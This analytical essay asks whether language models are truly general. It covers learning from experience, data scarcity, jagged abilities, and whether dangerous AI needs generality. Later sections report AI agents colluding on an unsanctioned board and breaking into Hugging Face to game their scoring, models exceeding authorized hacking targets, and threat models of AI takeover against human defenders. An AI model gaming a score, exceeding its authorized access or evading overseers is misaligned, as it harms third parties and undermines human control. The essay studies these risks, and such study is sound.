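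Patel also found that when he rewrote a model's bad paragraph and showed it his version, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved. But he complained that the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Software can save a summary of the session, but a summary leaves things out. He found that the programming tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because its summary hadn't recorded the reason for it.

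Training the lesson into the model's weights would make it permanent, but facts stored that way are harder to use, as the reversal curse shows. A model may learn as fast as a person within a session, but over months a person keeps building on what they learned, while a model has to rely on notes or on further training that works less well.

How much this matters depends on how good the notes are. Suppose a worker reads and hears 20,000 words a day, or 2.5 million over six months (125 working days). A model needs only the information that will matter later. Astra's results with the Standard harness, where it could keep only what it chose to write down, suggest that models have become better at choosing what to keep but still lose a lot.

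### One learner and many copies

Developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, whereas each person has to be educated separately. If a million copies of a model work at once, each copy's share of 10^13 words of training text is 10 million words, about what a child hears in two or three years. In a comment published with Patel's June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls this "learn once deploy many". He expects AI to reach very high performance despite poor sample efficiency, and thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it can learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

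Learning something once and sharing it among all copies of a model works for widely useful knowledge, such as chemistry or a programming language, but not for one editor's taste or one company's unwritten rules, which other copies don't need and which may come with only a few dozen examples. This limit is the strongest part of Patel's case, and it applies to much ordinary office work. It applies less to AI research, since a discovery about how to train models is useful to every copy.

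Copying also makes it more dangerous to solve models' poor sample efficiency than to leave it unsolved. Patel pointed out that copies could pool what they learn, so one model would in effect learn every job at once and might become superintelligent without any further improvement in its design. Greenblatt argues that if a model could learn as efficiently as a person, using as little computation as a brain, companies would already have enough computing power to make it vastly superhuman. A human brain does perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10^27 soon, over 3,000 times as many.

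Greenblatt notes that efficient learning might take a lot of computation, and Sutskever thinks neurons may compute more than people assume. In December, Patel said he expected AI's ability to learn on the job to arrive gradually, with early versions that work badly. Still, the data gap is less reassuring if one research advance might close much of it.

### When computing power outgrows the text

The fourth step is the claim that data will run short. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and pretraining computation grows fourfold. At those rates, five years would bring about 16% more text and about 1,000 times as much computation.

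The obvious response is to reuse the text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes shrinks rapidly. Kim and colleagues found that with too many passes, or too large a model, the loss on new text starts to rise, because the model has fitted details of its training text that don't apply to other text.

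They then looked for better methods, using 200 million tokens, not far from a childhood's worth of words. One was to penalize large parameter values about 30 times as heavily as developers usually do. Another was to train several models separately and average their predictions. They estimated how far each method could go with unlimited computing power:

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest achievable loss |
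|---|---|
| One model of unlimited size, stronger penalty | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, averaged | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for averaging | 3.27 |

When the researchers also made the separate models larger, the standard method would have needed about five times as much data to match the result. They could also train one small model to imitate eight, which kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. When they gave a pretrained model further training in mathematics, a similar approach did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual one did with 73 billion.

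Others report similar gains. In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), the company Q Labs used 100 million tokens to match the results of ordinary training on a billion. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that hiding random words in the training text, when added to a strong penalty, helped as much as having about 1.3 times the data. They also found that the Chinchilla formula fits badly once data is scarce. The formula implies that a shortage of text hurts models of every size equally, but in their experiments the shortage hurt large models more. Forecasters therefore can't simply extend the original curve past the point where new text runs out.

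Gains of five or ten times are valuable to a company short of text, but small next to a ratio of at least 10,000. The estimates by Kim and colleagues already assume unlimited computing power, so more of it won't close the rest of the gap with these methods. This supports Sutskever's view that something is missing, but it doesn't show that progress will stop, because developers can also use models to write new training text and set new problems for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before, so a shortage of text had evidently not yet stopped progress.

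### Actions in a game and months in a job

Astra needs fewer actions than people do on a new task, but building it took vastly more text than a person needs. These facts are compatible because the text was used before Astra met the task. In Chollet's definition of intelligence, the text mostly counts toward priors and the actions count as experience, and a learner with very large priors may need very little experience.

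For learning a job, the amount of experience needed matters more than the amount of reading done beforehand, because an employer cares how many weeks of mistakes to expect from a new hire. On that measure, models look much better than the ratio of words suggests. However, an ARC-AGI-3 game lasts a few minutes and gives instant feedback, whereas Patel's editors learned over months from vague reactions and from small things they noticed themselves. Sutskever thinks people can learn this way because they have a reliable sense of how well they are doing, and Greenblatt also lists judging one's own work as something models do worse than people.

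The amount of text still matters indirectly, because a model's priors are weakest in areas where it had little training text. Patel made this point about operating a computer by mouse and screen, for which there was no training corpus comparable to the web. A model may need few examples to learn a new programming job but many to learn a trade whose practitioners rarely write anything down.

A direct test would be to give a model and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for six months, with the same corrections from the same manager, and count how often each repeated a mistake. If the model stopped repeating mistakes as quickly as the employee did, Patel's objection would fail, even if the model had been trained on a million times as many words as the employee had ever read.

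## Uneven abilities: what a jagged profile is evidence for

Models learn some tasks from far fewer examples than others, so their abilities are uneven. In the extreme case, called a jagged profile, a model performs far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that look no harder. A jagged profile has at least four possible explanations, and some would weaken the generality premise much more than others. Critics often take it as a sign that scaling adds separate skills one at a time, which would weaken the premise.

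### The consultants' experiment

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could do some tasks at a superhuman level while struggling with seemingly basic ones, particularly perception. The word "jagged" for this unevenness caught on later, after an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023). One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

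The summary *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) compares consultants with and without GPT-4 on two assignments. On one, which had 18 subtasks about developing and marketing a product, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. The researchers designed the other, a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews, so that the AI would fail. Of the consultants without GPT-4, 84.5% got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it.

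These results suggest that many consultants couldn't tell when to distrust GPT-4. They are weaker evidence about GPT-4's own profile, because the experiment measured people working with the model, and one case designed to defeat the model can't show how common such cases are.

### Measuring unevenness against people

People are uneven too. A brilliant violinist may be bad at arithmetic. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore compare a model with a human population on each task:

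$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here x is the model's score on task i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of people's scores. Each z is capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped z values across tasks. A model that is equally far above people on every task has an index of zero.

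They work through an example with two tests, a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The last row here adds what a model with full marks on both would get:

| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Full marks on both | 2.50 | 1.57 | 0.47 |

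The index fell between the two Gemini models, but two tasks are too few to show that models' abilities are becoming more even. The last row also shows a problem with the method. Scores can't rise above 100%, so a model's index has to move toward 0.47 as its scores approach that limit, even if its real abilities are becoming less even. This matters because *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that the best scores on every major benchmark rose between 2020 and 2025, passing 90% at different times. Above that level, a test barely distinguishes between leading models.

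A human specialist would also get a high index, so a high index alone doesn't make a model's abilities strange. They are strange because of which tasks the model fails. According to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index noted that models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't reliably tell the time, which nearly every human gold medalist can do.

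### Simple questions asked sixteen times

A wrong answer may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that it has the ability but sometimes makes mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by asking 18 models simple questions repeatedly. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and they sampled six answers to each question.

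The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Given four attempts at each of the four questions in a group, they always got at least one right. But they got all 16 right only 85.8% of the time on average.

If a model made mistakes at random 3% of the time, it would get 16 answers in a row right 61% of the time (0.97^16). If it always failed the same 3% of groups and answered everything else correctly, the figure would be 97%. The real figure lies between the two, so the errors cluster in certain groups, but the models sometimes succeed in every one of those groups.

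The best models were more accurate on average than a single person, even though the selection of questions favored people. Four people answered the first question in each group, without tools, and were right 90.8% of the time. Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of the four people solved and that at least one model from an earlier panel had failed. They didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so we can't tell from this test whether people are more consistent than models.

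*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that models with nearly equal scores can also differ in how reliably they answer reworded questions. Such unreliability makes a jagged profile hard to work with. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a correct answer to one prompt is a poor guide to whether the model will correctly answer another that looks almost the same.

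### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimates that from August 1 to October 18, the company's own coding agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models and serving them to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports both figures.

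This is a large difference within one kind of work at one company. The figures don't include how often people succeed at the same tasks, so they don't quite show a jagged profile in the sense of Morris, Altman and colleagues. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. If they hand over routine monitoring but only their most difficult serving problems, the gap reflects those choices as much as the agents' abilities.

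It is hard to tell whether unevenness is shrinking, partly because the answer can depend on how it is measured. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gap grew from 10 percentage points to 11, but the success rate on longer tasks rose from 57% of the rate on shorter ones to 76%, so the profile became more even by that second measure. OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegated may explain part of the rise.

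### Four explanations

| Explanation | Where models should be weak | What should help | How far the gain should spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse training data | Subjects people rarely write about | More examples | Mostly within the subject |
| Answers that are hard to grade | Work with slow or disputed feedback | A reliable grader | To tasks that use the same methods |
| Little effort by developers | Skills few customers pay for | Money and staff | About as far as the training they paid for |
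| Missing memory or perception | Any task that needs it, whatever the subject | A change to the system | To all such tasks at once |

The first explanation is close to the memorization reading, and OpenAI's score table for *GPT-6 Astra* gives it some support. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but only 39.0% on a new version made from flaws of the previous three months. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%. A computer can check success in both versions, so ease of grading can't explain the drop. One possible explanation is that the models were familiar with the older flaws, though the new ones may also be harder. But Astra's score on the new flaws was about seven times Sol's, and having read more about old flaws is unlikely to account for all of that improvement.

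Ease of grading fits the timing of progress better. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which learn from graded answers, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three broad measures, one of them built from mathematics tests. Ease of grading fits the present profile less well. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) ranks language and social cognition among models' strongest abilities, though both are hard for a program to grade, and ranks planning and object permanence (knowing that hidden things still exist) among the weakest. Serving code is another poor fit, because OpenAI's agents usually fail at it even though a team can grade the code by running and timing it.

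The third explanation is that models are good at whatever developers have spent money on. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for individual skills. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) formulates a similar idea mathematically, treating training as a limited amount of change to the model's parameters. The theory predicts that more training toward a narrow goal does not necessarily make a model's abilities more even, but that reserving some of that change for a neglected skill can revive it. In practice, this explanation is hard to separate from the second, because developers put much of their effort into tasks whose answers are easy to grade.

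The fourth explanation has the clearest support in simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. We would expect this if the model never took in the relevant detail, since longer reasoning can't recover it. However, 58% of the questions came with pictures, so errors were less concentrated in visual questions than the 73% figure suggests. As for memory, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning, which shows that better memory can raise performance without retraining.

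### A network that learned one slot in five

In commercial models these causes are mixed together. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, built a game in which the causes are known. Each board has five slots, which hold four weights. A small network sees a series of boards and predicts the next board's category. A hidden mode sets the probabilities for the next board, and it depends only on the total weight in the first slot. A high total switches the mode on, a low total switches it off, and anything between leaves it unchanged.

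After training, a simple classifier could read the first slot's total from the network's internal activity 97% to 98% of the time, but the totals for the other four slots only 5% to 10% of the time. The network had learned the part of the addition that its goal required and little of the rest, much as the third explanation would predict.

The network's average error was under 0.0003 bits per prediction, but in some specially constructed sequences its probabilities were off by about 0.25, as much as if it had the mode completely wrong. As in the detective novel example, a very low average loss hid failures, even though the rule was short and the network had seen plenty of examples.

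Targeted training helped. When Tsiokos also trained the network to report all five totals and connected those reports to its predictions, the number of boards whose category it misread fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. Some failures remained even when the network was given the exact totals. The experiment shows that uneven training is enough to produce jaggedness, but because the game is far simpler than language, it doesn't show that uneven training is the main cause in chatbots.

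### What would separate the explanations

All four explanations allow targeted training to raise scores on a weak skill, so a higher score on that skill does little to distinguish them. It is more informative to test whether related skills improve too. Suppose developers trained a model on thousands of pictures of clocks. If it then also read pressure gauges and speedometers better, the training would have improved something general about how it sees. If it read only clocks better, the developers would have fixed one weakness and left similar ones in place, as in Chollet's game of whack-a-mole. If it still misread even clocks in an unusual style, sparse data would be the best explanation.

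Different models also often fail on different questions. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) compared 21 models on 16 benchmarks and found that choosing the best model for each question, in hindsight, cut the error rate by 54% compared with the best single model at the same cost. A deficiency shared by all the models can't explain those errors, because it would make them all fail on the same questions. Yet the study of cognitive profiles found roughly the same strengths and weaknesses in every system it tested. The broad weaknesses seem to have common causes, such as similar training text and similar designs, while many individual failures within them depend on accidents of a particular model's training.

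The generality premise is weakened most if developers' effort is the main cause, because developers would then have to work on each new ability separately and scaling alone would do little. If most weaknesses come from poor memory or perception, the premise is weakened least, since one improvement would help with many unfamiliar tasks. The evidence favors a mixture of these causes. Perception explains many of the remaining failures on simple questions, while grading and spending seem to better explain which abilities improved fastest.

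### The order in which abilities arrive

Abilities haven't arrived in the order in which people find them hard. Models proved famous theorems before they could dependably count mugs. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) groups test scores into four kinds of ability and compares three of them with people of different skill levels:

| Ability | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
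| Carrying out long tasks as an agent | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) | Probably above average people, below experts |

On a straight-line trend, models would pass the top groups in fluid intelligence in 2027 and 2028. Four of the index's ten runs settled on different positions for the human groups, which would move those dates by months or years. The first row also measures recall more than the ability to do science, as the index acknowledges. How easily a system can learn the material from text explains that row well, but the other two abilities depend more on how the system uses its knowledge.

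An average across abilities can hide most of what changes. Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, barely above its predecessor's 60.9 and below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Astra led on ARC-AGI-3, and its score for transcribing the sheet music of string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

A single weakness misleads in the other direction, because it may disappear in the next model or matter little to the work. *On Jaggedness* (2026) observes that people's outlook on AI tends to depend on whether they judge it by its best or its worst performance. Neither is right for all work. Suppose a project needs one monitoring task and one piece of serving code, and an agent succeeds at the first 79% of the time and the second 25% of the time, which are OpenAI's figures. If the two outcomes are independent, the agent finishes the project unaided about 20%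 of the time, and the weak skill accounts for most of the failures. If an engineer writes the serving code, the agent's part succeeds 79% of the time and the weakness hardly matters.

The weak skill to watch in fully automated AI research is probably judgment about what is worth trying. OpenAI staff criticized their agents' judgment in interviews and credited people with those ideas behind Astra that the study sampled. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

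## Whether dangerous AI has to be general

An AI system that has poor judgment about research ideas, or that miscounts coffee mugs, may still be able to do great harm. Many deflationary arguments go straight from "models aren't general" to "danger isn't near". But the premise that a sufficiently general system could do catastrophic harm doesn't rule out that a less general one could too. To reach the reassuring conclusion, a critic has to show that catastrophic harm requires generality, and whether it does depends on the kind of harm.

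### Three kinds of harm

| Harm | What the AI has to do | What people contribute | Would recombining known techniques be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of expert skill | Give someone the abilities of a specialist | The goal, and whatever the AI can't do | Often, if specialists already know how to do the damage |
| Damage by autonomous agents | Carry out many steps with software and recover from mistakes | A task, access and too little supervision | Often, in familiar settings such as computer networks |
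| Lasting loss of human control | Gain power and keep it while people try to take it back | Growing reliance on AI | Disputed |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, also lists different ingredients for different routes. For misuse, and for an AI that acts on its own against its developers' intentions, it writes the danger as

$$\rho_{\text{misuse}} = f(C, X, M_u, W) \qquad \rho_{\text{auto}} = g(C, A, X, P, S, M_a, W)$$

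Both functions include the AI's capability C, its access to the outside world X, and the weakness of safeguards W. The function for misuse adds M_u, the severity of the harm a person intends. The function for the other route replaces M_u with M_a, the degree to which the AI's behavior departs from what its developers intended, and adds autonomy A, persistence P and strategic competence S. Nobody has measured these functions, so they show only which factors to look for.

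The analysis warns against simply multiplying the factors, because a single zero would then make the whole risk zero. Deflationary arguments often treat generality as a factor without which there is no risk. That is reasonable only if nothing can substitute for generality, and in misuse a person can supply much of what the AI lacks. However, knowledge and planning aren't always enough. A biological attack also takes materials, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes controls on reagents among the possible safeguards.

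### Hacking with known kinds of flaw

An attacker who wants to break into software has to find a flaw and develop an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to do something the software shouldn't allow. Most attacks combine known methods, so a very good interpolator might be enough. It would only have to recognize a familiar kind of flaw in a program it had never seen. Hacking also gives the quick, exact feedback that has helped models in mathematics, since an exploit either works or fails.

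In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of the model's hacking ability. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence, combining about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit development. It found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

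The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organizations, publicly recorded serious flaws were at 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organizations securing their software, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

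Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers but said the model hadn't found any entirely new classes of flaw. Two other companies, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noted that it could chain several minor flaws into a serious exploit. Someone who thinks models only recombine known techniques would expect these results, but these abilities are dangerous anyway. Epoch AI concludes that if such abilities became widely available, developers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

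Later models are stronger. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in the company's safety framework, and that during one test the model discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Those flaws may belong to known kinds, so this doesn't refute the interpolation reading, but an attack can take down a company's network whether or not it uses a new kind of flaw.

Marcus has long argued that language models generalize poorly, and he is also the clearest example of someone who fears capable but brittle systems. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating and doubted that the model was generally intelligent. But he called that question a red herring, because Mythos "may wreak havoc" even if it is unreliable outside areas such as programming and mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude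 Mythos #3*, likewise saw danger in a particular ability, judging that the model's hacking had become quite scary while its other abilities probably had not.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) extends this argument to catastrophic risks. It contends that safety researchers have underestimated cyberwarfare because they attribute the worst risks to a future superintelligence and pay too little attention to the nature of computer networks and what AI can already do.

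But defenders can use the same recombination. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Defenders can also search their own code before an attacker sees it. But they have to install the fix on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. Whether a very good interpolator makes the world less safe therefore depends heavily on how quickly people install fixes.

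### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents carried out a serious attack that nobody had asked for. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

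The agents were capable but brittle, and they put much of their effort into satisfying a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built into the scorer. The incident shows that poor judgment doesn't necessarily make a system safer, since a more sensible system might have done less damage.

It also shows how a group can make up for the limits of its members. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and they had so much material that they relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

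People have drawn opposite conclusions from the incident. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, is among those who think catastrophe is remote. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that scaling language models alone won't be nearly enough to produce superintelligence, and that OpenAI was reckless to run the experiment as it did. He expects similar harm in the near future, but describes it as "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

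Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the incident far more serious. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the misbehavior known six months earlier. Cotra thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. This could plausibly lead to a takeover as the company hands more of its work to increasingly capable models.

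Neither conclusion follows directly from what happened. Being halfway to a takeover has no clear meaning unless we know how hard the second half is, and it may be much harder than the first. But Newport's "mayhem" describes what these agents did while pursuing a test score, and agents with a more ambitious goal might have used the same skills to do much worse.

### Safe behavior has to generalize too

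After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond its authorized target. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra is the better hacker, so a model can become more capable and better behaved at the same time.

How well Astra would behave in a situation unlike the test depends on how well it generalizes. If models can handle only situations close to their training, as the deflationary readings suggest, safe behavior may also fail in unfamiliar ones. Marcus said in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) that "you can't really align" language models, because they may ignore even simple instructions not to make things up or do harm. Morris, Altman and colleagues call a similar danger the "Golem Problem", in which a system has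 superhuman skill in a narrow area but lacks the common sense to use it safely. Weak generalization may therefore limit what a model can achieve and also make its behavior less predictable.

### Why taking control might require generality

Newport has a stronger case on lasting loss of control. A hacker may need to succeed only once, but an AI system that tried to take control would have to keep succeeding for months against people who changed their defenses whenever they discovered something. A model has no past AI takeovers to learn from. It also couldn't practice by trial and error against real opponents, because a failed attempt would put them on guard. Models have instead had their greatest successes on problems that stay the same between attempts and where a wrong answer does little harm.

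Tests of Mythos mostly don't address this difficulty. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, notes that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. According to passages quoted in *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a Hacker News discussion, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model lost no points for setting off alerts.

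In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives a reason to expect this weakness to last. She observes that people can still trick models with enough time and effort. This hardly matters to a scientist using a model for research, but it matters a great deal in a conflict, where the other side will look for such weaknesses.

The more different abilities a takeover requires, the more likely an AI is to fail because it lacks one of them. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that a fast catastrophe requires four things together: sufficient intelligence, sufficient knowledge, a quick way to turn them into control, and the use of that control for catastrophic ends. Suppose a plan had ten stages, each requiring a different skill, and an AI had a 95% chance of completing each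 of nine stages but only a 10% chance of completing the tenth. Its chance of completing the whole plan would be about 6% (0.95^9 × 0.10). Defenders who knew which skill was weak could also make the AI need it more often.

Morris, Altman and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that a system with very uneven abilities may have to depend on people for what it can't do well, and that this arguably makes it less likely to escape control than a system with more even abilities. *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* similarly argues that the defects of early general AI might give people enough time to prevent extinction.

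The argument's main weakness is that nobody knows which abilities a takeover would require. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that discussions of sudden loss of control tend to produce few concrete scenarios or risk models. According to the paper, the AI wouldn't need to intend a catastrophe, only to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that led to one. This requirement is demanding, but an AI could meet it while falling well short of human-level ability at everything.

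*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers an AI that is superhuman at something like hacking and about as good as a person at long-term planning, but lacks deep strategic foresight. Such an AI might attempt a takeover too early, when it was unlikely to succeed. Even if it failed to gain lasting control, an assault on infrastructure or weapons systems could kill many people. An AI may therefore not need to be general to make a catastrophic attempt, even if it would need to be general to succeed.

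### Filling the gaps from outside

The rest of a system can make up for weaknesses in the model it uses. A calculator makes up for poor multiplication, and notes make up for poor memory. Toner expects teams of people and AI to remain useful for a long time because people can compensate for an AI's weaknesses. That would also apply to a criminal group, or to employees who didn't realize what they were helping with. Other models can help too, since different models often fail on different questions.

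Developers may also close the gaps for commercial reasons. A commenter on *The bullseye framework* points out that taking control of people has much in common with running a multinational corporation. Both involve strategic planning, persuasion, cybersecurity and managing large organizations, and companies will want AI that is good at all of these.

If so, the danger could rise suddenly. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* compares dangerous abilities to the pieces of a puzzle. A system with all but one of them might be safe, and adding the last could make it dangerous with very little warning. In the ten-stage example, raising the weak skill alone from 10% to 95% would raise the overall chance from 6% to 60%. A long record without disasters would therefore be poor evidence that the next model is safe.

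But outside help also gives defenders more chances to stop a system. They can cut off its access to tools, and people who notice something wrong can refuse to cooperate or raise the alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends several independent layers of defense, so that one can hold if another fails. Three layers that each stop 90% of attempts would together let through one in a thousand if their failures were unrelated. An intelligent opponent would look for a weakness the layers share, so many more attempts could get through.

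### Automated research as a route to generality

AI could also help to remove the gaps by doing the research that produces more general models. Toner describes this as the standard reason for expecting unevenness to disappear, but doubts that it will happen so neatly. A model could begin this process without being general, as long as it was good at AI research, which is one of the skills developers most want it to have.

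*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates three claims that people often merge:

- AI can help with AI research.
- The improved AI then helps more, which creates a feedback loop.
- The process can continue with little human direction.

Evidence for the first is plentiful, but it doesn't establish the other two. According to the analysis, such a loop is also neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe. The loop could make control harder by speeding up development, but it could also improve testing and defense.

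Morris, Altman and colleagues point out that engineering is a major bottleneck in machine-learning research, so a model that writes excellent code could speed up the work even if it had few new ideas. The size of the speedup depends on how much work is left for people. If engineering took 60% of the time on a project and AI made it ten times faster, the project would take 46% as long as before (40% + 6%), a speedup of about 2.2. Even instant engineering would give a speedup of only 2.5. For a larger speedup, AI would have to help choose ideas and interpret results. In Epoch AI's experiment, two models fell far short of inventing a training method as good as a human one.

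Even a modest speedup in AI development could undermine a defense that relies on a model's weaknesses. If a company released a much-improved model every two months and defenders took three months to find a weakness and prepare to use it, the company would replace each model before they were ready.

Newport rejects the whole argument. In his view, labs appeal to self-improving AI, an idea from the 1960s, to avoid explaining how they would build a superintelligence. This is a fair complaint about forecasts that leave out the intermediate steps, but it doesn't show those steps are impossible.

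### A more general successor

A third group agrees with Newport that language models won't become superintelligent, but considers catastrophe likely. In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) expects the catastrophic threat to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. He thinks language models will never found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He argues that people can do this, so some learning algorithm must be capable of it. He calls the problems that arise before that algorithm is discovered "a lesser problem".

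Byrnes guesses that once this new kind of AI did anything impressive, it might take zero to 30 person-years of further research to make it superintelligent, and that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level version. Tens of thousands of groups could then build one. The brain shows only that such an algorithm exists, not that it is simple or needs little computing power. But if Byrnes is right, the limits of language models would be no protection against this new kind of AI, and rules aimed at giant data centers would do little to control it.

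Byrnes also predicted that language models would be no more central to finding the new algorithm than earlier research tools such as Google. He gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might resist even billions of dollars of investment. Seventeen months later, Alpöge and Claude proved it. This makes it harder to argue that language models will be only minor tools in the search for a new algorithm, although an expert guided the work and a proof isn't a new kind of learning algorithm.

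Even without their help, the wait might be short. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, applies a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which says that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the last comparable breakthrough was a years ago, the chance of another within t years is

$$\frac{t}{a+t}$$

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. This is weak evidence, because the rule uses only the length of the wait so far. It also assumes that one advance of that size would be enough. But anyone who concludes that danger is decades away because language models are a dead end still needs a reason to think their replacement will take that long.

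## How far a deflationary reading should move a forecast

Someone who thinks language models only memorize, compress or interpolate will probably reject the date premise, that present trends lead to dangerously general AI within a few years. They may mean that present methods will stall before they produce general AI, or that general AI is far off. The deflationary readings bear directly on the first claim because they are about present methods. The second claim also depends on how soon someone would find what those methods lack.

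Byrnes expects a stall but not necessarily a long wait. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that the more brain-like AI he fears is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, counting from 2025. Only five years separated the first large language models in 2018 from GPT-4, and companies wouldn't first have to build huge data centers and train thousands of experts for the next approach. But researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the brain's learning method without finding it, and Byrnes doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years. On this view, a deflationary reading should greatly lower the probability of general AI within five years but hardly change the probability within 25.

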